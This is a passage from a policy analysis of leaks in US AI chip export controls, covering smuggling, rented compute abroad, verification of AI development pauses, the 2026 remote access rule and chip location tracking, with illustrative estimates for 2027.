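| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building that size | 3 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 3 × 10^24 |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the chips fit in a 12-metre container | 3 × 10^23 |

Joshua Clymer's program for finding data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100e depends on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do much better. Even so, the smallest site that satellites can reliably find may be about 30 times larger than the site needed to break MIRI's limit.

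Electricity records have the same weakness. A site using 10 megawatts day and night stands out to a utility, although it could also be a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. A site using 100 kilowatts looks like any of millions of ordinary commercial customers. A government that wanted to hide a larger site could also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and notes that some aircraft carriers have reactors that could supply this. It adds that chips' computing power per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year, so the same power supply can run more compute every year.

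Engineering constraints also limit concealment. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that a state might try to hide chips from satellites by putting them on the seabed, but that it is unclear whether this is feasible at the scale needed for frontier training. On land, Koopmanschap and Barten consider it difficult to hide 100,000 H100e, though they don't rule out that a determined state could hide between 10,000 and 100,000.

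Besides looking from above, inspectors could trace chips through their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data to the companies that own them. China holds about 1.1 million of the rest, and various smaller or unknown owners hold nearly 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify most of these owners, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell investigators where it is, but they can ask the owner.

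People may be the best source of information about the smallest sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) argues that whistleblower programmes and records of each chip's movements could work even if a developer split its project across small clusters. Scher and colleagues also propose questioning technicians and monitoring the businesses that repair smuggled chips. These businesses are a promising place to start because Nvidia won't service smuggled chips, so someone else in China has to repair them.

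A secret project also needs researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, far fewer than the chips an inspector would have to trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with research limits, including some aimed at covert projects. Interviewing researchers is intrusive, but it might expose a project whose chips can't be detected from outside.

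### How far a hidden project could get

A project could break a training limit without causing a catastrophe. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP today would be less capable than many that anyone can download. A hidden project would become dangerous if it went beyond the level where everyone else had stopped, which would take either many more chips or much better methods.

Suppose rivals froze development at today's frontier, where a training run takes 2 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and one of them hid 100,000 H100e. If the compute needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, then after about two to three years the hidden chips could match the frozen frontier with a 90-day run. With 10,000 H100e, this would take four or five years. These times would double if methods improved at half the old rate, which is plausible for a small secret team that could no longer read new research. The project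 would also need compute for experiments, which these estimates ignore.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, with verified limits on both sides. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. If the world has 52 million H100e at the end of 2026, the missing 1.5% would be 780,000 H100e, slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the compute smuggled into China through 2025.

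The scenario nevertheless treats a covert project as manageable. In one version, the project has about 500,000 H100e in a world with about 200 million, and it is expected to advance slowly on the assumption that compute largely determines the speed of research. This small share is only partly reassuring, because if everyone else has stopped large training runs, a project with one four-hundredth of the world's compute could be running the biggest one. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

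A long pause gives a hidden project more time and also lets a cheater catch up faster. In Gan's model, both sides stop improving their models but continue to install chips. A follower that began cheating on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. It would need 8.6 months if it waited a year to start, and 5.7 if it waited two. Smuggling that continued during the pause would shorten these times further. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan's example assumes, cooperation can last almost 19 months before neither side is willing to pay for the monitoring it requires. Doubling every three months reduces that to about 11 months.

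These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. The example also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable. A follower that cheated from the start would pass the leader's frozen level, but the leader would restart after the 36-month pause and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only the final result matters, the follower gains much less by cheating.

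### Whether the number of hidden chips matters

If China declared that it had found 400,000 smuggled H100e and placed them all under inspection, it could be telling the truth, since the figure is within Epoch AI's range. But an American official who believed the median estimate would suspect China of hiding another 260,000, and one who believed the top of the range would suspect another 1.2 million. China could not easily prove either official wrong, because smugglers falsified the records it would need.

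Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. China's suspicion would be reasonable even if all smuggling stopped. Americans could hide as many H100e as smugglers have probably moved into China by concealing only about one in seventy of those outside China, and American companies own a large share of them.

It wouldn't remove the American fear either. The 325 H100e that could break MIRI's limit are about 0.02% of what China would have had without any leaks, and the Chinese government could take them from Huawei's factories. A government determined to cheat therefore doesn't need smuggled chips, though they do make an honest declaration harder to check.

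For an agreement with limits as low as MIRI's, suspicion therefore seems to matter more than the exact number of smuggled chips. Cutting the stock from 660,000 H100e to 66,000 would still leave 200 times as many as it takes to break the limit. The cut would help more if the limits were higher, because 66,000 H100e would be too few for a hidden project to reach 10^27 FLOP in 90 days using smuggled chips alone. With fewer unexplained chips, inspectors would also have fewer leads to follow.

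Inspectors may not need to catch every violation. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of discovering a secret programme in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, because both countries lose a great deal if the race resumes. A government might accept those odds if the worst outcome were a temporary disadvantage, but would be much less likely to if it believed that a single undetected project could kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues fear.

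### Whether the controls themselves feed the race

Some critics think the leaks are a smaller problem than the controls themselves. If the United States tries to keep China behind, they argue, Chinese leaders will conclude that they must build their own chips and win the race. The controls would then produce the competition that makes restraint difficult. Tan raises a similar concern about cloud restrictions, which could push Beijing to produce all its own chips sooner. The United States would then eventually lose its lead in compute and its leverage over China's access to chips.

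*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article that argues the controls may be accelerating Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use their limited compute more efficiently. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) also links the controls to China's work on efficient models and software, but notes that the controls made AI development there more costly and uncertain. DeepSeek's small training runs fit this argument. But any developer benefits from using less compute, including one with plenty of chips, and Chinese companies publish many of their methods, so American developers can adopt them too. The pressure to be efficient seems unlikely to have made up for losing access to the best chips, since Chinese companies still pay smugglers up to twice the normal price for chips.

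The claim that the controls encourage China to make its own chips has more support, since Beijing held back even H200s licensed for export. It is harder to know what Beijing would have done without the controls. It might still have wanted its own chip industry, but less urgently.

Defenders of the controls reply that leaks are only the compute that got through. Erich Grunewald, who expected smuggling to fall sharply in 2026, thinks the controls work despite the leaks. Smuggled chips cost more and arrive in smaller numbers, and companies that rent chips can lose access to them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. Added to what China had at the end of 2025, those chips would double its compute again. By the formula above,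 that would save Chinese developers another 3.5 to 6 months, about as much time as all the leaks save them.

The Council on Foreign Relations goes too far in calling it virtually impossible for Huawei to catch up. It says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's estimates, a thirteenfold increase in Huawei's 2026 production would bring it to half of Nvidia's. That gap is still very large, and it gives the controls several more years to matter.

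But the lead improves safety only if someone uses it to slow down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that governments that abandon safety oversight for a short technological lead accept permanent risks in return for temporary benefits. A government that values the lead for its own sake will be reluctant to give up any of it. If American developers spend every extra month building more capable systems, stopping the leaks would slow China without giving anyone more time for safety work.

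The two countries could instead bargain over the controls. Scher and colleagues would let countries that joined their agreement buy AI chips, with inspectors tracking every sale, and would by default deny sales to countries that stayed out. This would give China a reason to join that it wouldn't have if it could already buy the chips freely. Leaks weaken this offer, because a country that can smuggle or rent what it needs has less to gain by accepting inspectors.

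## How far new rules and chip tracking could shrink the leak

The remote access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is the first American measure aimed at the larger of the two leaks. By then, Chinese companies were renting about 1 million H100e abroad. Strict enforcement could end most of that rental within months, but gaps in the rule could let much of it continue. The rule also does not affect chips already smuggled into China.

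### What the rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that export rules did not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule avoids this limit by regulating the chips instead of the service. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they will go to a data centre that gives companies from restricted countries a significant amount of computing power. The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

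A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Spring, the Singapore company that rented chips in Norway, would count because ByteDance owns it.

A significant amount means more than 12 million TPP. According to Morrison Foerster, this limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Otherwise a provider could stay under the limit by splitting a customer's cluster between two buildings. The rule also covers chips inside foreign-made servers, and data centres that start serving Chinese customers long after buying their chips.

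BIS will consider licence applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it applies to sending Blackwell chips to Chinese-owned companies in Malaysia. How much compute Chinese companies can rent in 2027 therefore depends partly on how often BIS approves applications.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. This threat is serious for a company such as Oracle, which will want Nvidia's next chips, but weaker for a small provider that depends on one Chinese customer and already has the chips it needs, because those chips will keep running. Chips age quickly, though, so the threat should become more effective every year.

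The rule's other main part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. This could reduce smuggling as well as renting. Most of the large smuggling cases allegedly went through Southeast Asia, where a front company could order servers without a BIS licence. Smugglers may move to unlisted countries such as India, which C4ADS found on existing smuggling routes. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and the department has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls.

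*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States don't need the five-country licence if they file monthly reports. They are not exempt from the remote access licence, so Oracle can bring chips into Malaysia without the five-country licence but would still need permission to let ByteDance use a large number of them.

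ByteDance may also be able to avoid the remote access licence through an exemption. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the licence doesn't apply to computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show someone, subject to reporting requirements. BIS argues that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. But ByteDance is the largest known renter, and its business is built on video recommendations. It could use the same Blackwell chips to rank videos at some times and train a language model at others. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor their customers' workloads, so unless that changes, the exemption depends on ByteDance reporting its use honestly.

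### What 760 H100s can do

At about 15,800 TPP per H100, the threshold comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

The limit is equivalent to 760 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips. It is also equivalent to about 300 Blackwell chips, so four of Nvidia's 72-Blackwell racks fall just below it and five exceed it. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s supply about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

| Use | H100e | Relative to the threshold |
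|---|---|---|
| Run Kimi K3 | 32 | 4% |
| Break the ban on new models in MIRI's draft agreement, in 90 days | 325 | 43% |
| Train a biological model the size of Evo 2 in 90 days | 720 | 95% |
| DeepSeek's final run for V3 | 2,048 | 2.7 times |
| DeepSeek's final run for V4-Pro | 5,000–6,300 | 7–8 times |
| ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani | 90,000 | About 120 times |
| A frontier training run in late 2026 | 650,000 or more | Over 800 times |

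Every known rental with a published chip count is well above the limit. The smallest, in Norway, had more than 5,000 H100e. If BIS refuses the licences and the data centres comply, the rule would end these deals, which are the only realistic way for a Chinese developer to train near the frontier on leaked chips.

The rule would miss most of the dangers that need little compute. BIS justifies it partly by the risk that advanced AI could help develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks. Yet a Chinese customer can rent enough H100s to run 23 copies of Kimi K3 without anyone needing a licence, and anyone outside the restricted countries can rent as many as they can afford. The threshold is also just high enough to allow training another Evo 2. Even a much lower threshold would help little, because Chinese companies could run and train such models on chips they already have.

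DeepSeek's V3 illustrates what a patient developer could do below the limit. DeepSeek reported that training the model took about 2.8 million H800-hours. A cluster of 760 chips provides 1.64 million chip-hours in 90 days, so it would have needed about five months to train V3. That would have been a real gap in December 2024, when V3 was among the best open-weight models. The gap matters less now because anyone can download a better model.

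However, the threshold is fixed while training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP can now achieve about what took 1.8 × 10^25 two years ago, when V3 came out. In another two years, the compute needed would fall by a further factor of eight. BIS would have to lower the threshold repeatedly to keep restricting the same capabilities.

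A developer could also rent from several unconnected providers. Seven to nine sites of 750 H100s each could have supplied as much compute as V4-Pro's final run used, with each site below the limit. If the developer connected the sites for one training run, they might count as linked, but the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, and each supplier would see only its own part. The data centres have to investigate who owns their customers, which makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

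Chips split up like this would be much better for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users than for pre-training a large model. The rule therefore restricts large training runs more than an AI company's other work. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to adapt by training models in China and running the finished ones abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

### Renting chips inside the United States

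A Chinese developer can probably still rent any number of Blackwell chips in the United States without a licence. The licence requirement covers data centres "wherever located", but it applies only when a company exports a chip, re-exports it, or transfers it within a foreign country. When Nvidia sells a chip to a data centre in Texas, it does none of these things. BIS also says its aim is to control the use of computing power in foreign data centres.

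This gap may have mattered little until now because, Tan suspects, most Chinese companies prefer to rent where the American government can't watch them so easily. But a developer that loses its cluster in Malaysia because of the rule may settle for an American one, and American cloud companies would welcome the business. They have refused to say how much of their compute already serves Chinese firms.

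In June 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would require American cloud companies to run know-your-customer checks. The companies would have to determine whether certain foreign entities were using data centres in the United States to train AI models, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026). The bill did not yet have a number.

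Such checks would not reduce the leak by themselves, because a provider that discovered a Chinese customer behind a shell company could keep serving it unless another law prohibited doing so. But they would let governments count how much compute Chinese firms rent instead of guessing, and help them judge how close a Chinese developer is to the frontier.

### The Remote Access Security Act and the rule's legal basis

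The rule's lawyers had to base it on a physical transfer of goods. That is straightforward when Nvidia ships new chips to a data centre it knows will serve ByteDance. It is more doubtful when a data centre in Malaysia that bought its chips lawfully in 2025 merely signs up a Chinese customer, because the chips don't move. BIS treats the change of use as needing a licence, even if the owner had no part in the original export.

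Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". A provider facing a heavy penalty could cite the bureau's own opinions from 2009 and 2014, which the industry had relied on for years. The counterargument is that those opinions concerned the sale of computing as a service, while export law has long restricted what buyers may do with sensitive goods. That argument seems strong for new shipments but weaker for chips already abroad, which provide most of the rented compute.

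The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of this by extending export controls to remote access. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in 2025. By mid-November 2026 it had passed the House, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but it had not become law. Unless the Senate acts very quickly, the bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters will have to start again in the next one.

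The Remote Access Security Act would make restrictions on rented compute harder to challenge in court. It could also let BIS regulate rentals inside the United States, which the present rule doesn't cover because nothing is exported. Passing the act would not automatically remove any rented compute, because BIS would still have to write and enforce the restrictions. The act would work best alongside the know-your-customer bill, which would identify the Chinese customers that the act could let BIS stop cloud providers from serving.

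### Tracking where chips are

Location verification is aimed at smuggling instead. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to check where exported AI chips are. ABC News lists chip tracking among the proposals senators were still considering in November, so exporters do not yet have to provide it.

One method uses the time that signals take to travel. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and they have to make the trip both ways, so

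maximum distance = round-trip time × 100 kilometres per millisecond.

If a server in Johor gets a valid reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply, however good its connection. Because the speed of light sets this minimum, a smuggler could fake a nearby location only by extracting the chip's key and leaving a device in Malaysia that uses it to reply.

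Regular checks that require each chip to sign a reply with a key would have made the two largest alleged diversions much harder. In the Supermicro case, inspectors allegedly counted replicas of servers that had already left, and replicas have no key to sign a reply. At Megaspeed, Nvidia had to visit sites and catalogue machines before anyone could say that about 50,000 chips were missing. With the checks, those chips would have stopped replying, and investigators could have asked about them within days.

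A chip that doesn't reply hasn't necessarily been smuggled, though. It may be in storage, under repair or in a secure facility without an internet connection. Network congestion may also delay a reply. Investigators would have to follow up both missing and slow replies, and a smuggler who expected them to take several weeks to visit could move the rest of a shipment first.

Tracking would also do nothing about remote access, because a rented chip in Malaysia is where its owner said it would be. It could reduce future smuggling, but it would not recover the chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to install new software that reveals their location. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 was 480,000 H100e. If smuggling returned to that rate and tracking stopped half of it, China would receive 240,000 fewer H100e a year, or about a quarter of what Chinese companies rent.

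Chip tracking could also deter lawful customers. Chinese authorities raised security concerns about the H20 in 2025, and buyers elsewhere might not want a chip that reports to a foreign government either. Delay-based checks are less intrusive than this suggests, since they show only roughly how far away a chip is, not what it is computing, but buyers might not trust that description.

### Whether BIS can enforce the rule

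The rule gives BIS a lot of new work. It has to assess licence applications for five countries, review existing data centres before mid-February, read reports from exempt companies, and trace customers' real owners through layers of shell companies. If the average site served Chinese customers with 5,000 H100e, roughly the size of the Norwegian deal, 1 million H100e would be spread over about 200 sites, which a modest team could examine. If customers split up their work to stay near the threshold, there would be over 1,300 sites, and BIS would not know where most of them were.

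More inspectors would also help with smuggling, but only if they did better inspections. Replicas could fool any number of inspectors who only counted boxes. Checking serial numbers, power use and whether the machines run takes more time and skill, which is a reason to combine more staff with location checks.

The Megaspeed case suggests that staff shortages are not the only problem. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 and carried out checks with Singapore's police in June 2025, according to a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice departments reported by ABC News. The government did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist the company but Commerce had not. Trump described this as a disagreement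 over how friendly to be with China, which more inspectors would not have resolved.

Commerce stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS now has to decide cases individually under a rule that others wrote, and it has recently been slow to act. It went eighteen months without replacing the AI Diffusion Rule, and AsiaOne reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies in that time.

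Enforcement may be stronger from now on. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, thinks the new rule will affect China much more than blacklisting a single company. She says the Nvidia scandal has weakened the case for selling chips to China and that policy is moving towards tighter controls. Congressional pressure may also make it embarrassing for BIS to approve licences freely. But the US reversed its H20 policy within three months in 2025, so a shift of mood in November 2026 is not strong evidence about enforcement at the end of 2027.

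### Where Chinese customers would go instead

Some renters will surely buy smuggled chips instead, as critics of the rule expect, particularly since Nvidia has also stopped shipping its licensed chips to China. But smugglers would struggle to replace 1 million H100e of rented compute. Even in 2025, probably their best year, they smuggled only about half that much, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Since then they have lost the alleged Supermicro operation, and exports to their main transit countries now need licences. Smuggled chips are also more expensive, harder to repair and more scattered than rented ones, so each is worth less to a developer.

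Chinese-made chips are the other substitute. Huawei's 2026 output, about 880,000 H100e, is nearly as large as the rented stock, but Chinese companies were already going to use those chips. Huawei's chips replace rented ones only if the rule leads Huawei to make more than it otherwise would have, and memory currently limits its production more than demand does. The rule also leaves Chinese chip designers fewer ways to get advanced chips made in foreign factories. In the longer run, though, losing rented chips gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to pay for Huawei's improvement, and that effect could outlast the rule.

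Beijing could close some of the gap at once by letting in licensed H200s. If the reported stockpile of 600,000 in Hong Kong exists and belongs to Chinese buyers, admitting it would replace more than half of the rented compute with chips that Washington approved. A tight rule on renting has less effect when Washington allows large sales and only Chinese customs blocks them.

Lost sales are a more immediate objection. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. At $1.95 per H100e per hour, that would rent about 736,000 H100e for one year or 147,000 for five. The lower figure is more realistic because Chinese customers in Southeast Asia usually sign for five years or longer. That lower figure is about 15% of the compute that Chinese companies were renting, a noticeable effect for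 a rule less than three weeks old. However, some of the delayed deals may still go ahead with licences, and much of the lost business was presumably for chips that had not yet been installed.

American companies can make up those sales if demand elsewhere exceeds supply. A Blackwell chip that ByteDance can't rent will probably go to someone else, perhaps at a slightly lower price. Malaysian developers who borrowed against Chinese contracts can't adjust so easily. Washington also gives up some of the leverage that Tan describes. Case-by-case licensing keeps part of it, because BIS can grant access for a limited time and refuse to renew it.

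### How China might respond

EconoTimes reports that China's Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures on 17 November and that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China would do what was necessary to protect its rights. The threat is credible because Beijing's rare-earth restrictions in 2025 ended with both sides backing down.

China has a chance to bargain before the rule takes full effect. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on the day it came into force and left the dispute over chips unresolved, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They were expected to meet again in December. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, more than five weeks before existing data centres need licences. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January and could revise the rule afterwards. Washington could also make a concession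 without revising the rule, by approving licence applications.

Hawks can fairly argue that China would have found other reasons to use its control of rare earths, and that giving way each time teaches Beijing to threaten more often. But China would still do damage if it followed through. A fight over rented chips could also end the agreement to improve communication about AI risks that came out of earlier Trump–Xi meetings. For someone concerned with catastrophic risk, that might be a more serious loss than any loss of trade.

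### An illustration for 2027

The figures below are an illustration, not a forecast. They start from 1 million H100e rented abroad at the end of 2026 and 710,000 smuggled. The smuggled total is Epoch AI's median of 660,000 plus Grunewald's 50,000 for 2026.

Under the old law, rentals would have followed the Institute for Progress's forecast and reached 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, with another 50,000 smuggled. Under weak enforcement, BIS approves many licences, ByteDance makes full use of the recommender exemption, and rentals grow half as much as the institute expected. Smuggling rises to 100,000 for the year. Under strong enforcement, BIS refuses most licences and data centres obey, leaving 250,000 H100e rented in small clusters, exempt systems and American data centres. Smuggling then returns to its 2025 level of 480,000, unless chip tracking halves it.

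| Illustrative case | Rented, end of 2027 (H100e) | Smuggled in total (H100e) | Leaked compute (H100e) | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old law | 2.8 million | 0.76 million | 3.56 million | 2.6% |
| Weak enforcement | 1.9 million | 0.81 million | 2.71 million | 2.0% |
| Strong enforcement | 0.25 million | 1.19 million | 1.44 million | 1.1% |
| Strong enforcement with chip tracking | 0.25 million | 0.95 million | 1.20 million | 0.9% |

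Strong enforcement of the new rules cuts the leak by about 60% compared with the old law. Rentals fall by 2.55 million H100e, though extra smuggling offsets 430,000 of that. Tracking removes another 240,000 H100e, but this probably overstates what it could do in 2027, because Congress has not passed the tracking bill and manufacturers would need time to comply. Even with weak enforcement, the leak is smaller than under the old law, but it still grows by a million H100e in a year.

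The starting figure for smuggling may be too low. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis says its data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At 945 H100e per megawatt, that would be about 1.4 million H100e. If all were smuggled, the starting stock would be twice the 710,000 used here. Even perfect enforcement from now on would then leave more leaked compute in China than the table's entire last row.

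The delay to Chinese developers would be modest. The institute expected China to have 8.8 million H100e at the end of 2027. If that figure included smuggled chips, strong enforcement without tracking would reduce it to about 6.7 million. With effective compute growing fourfold to twelvefold a year, that reduction would delay Chinese developers by 1.3 to 2.4 months. Weak enforcement would delay them by less than a month. If China's other chips do only 40% as much training work per H100e as the leaked ones, strong enforcement would delay them by roughly two to four months.

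Strong enforcement also changes where the leaked chips are. Under the old law, almost four-fifths of them would have been in foreign data centres, where Washington could have found them and cut them off. Under strong enforcement without tracking, more than four-fifths are in China, and the hidden stock is 430,000 H100e larger than under the old law. This leaves a Chinese developer with less leaked compute for training a large model, but makes it harder for an inspector to verify a pause.
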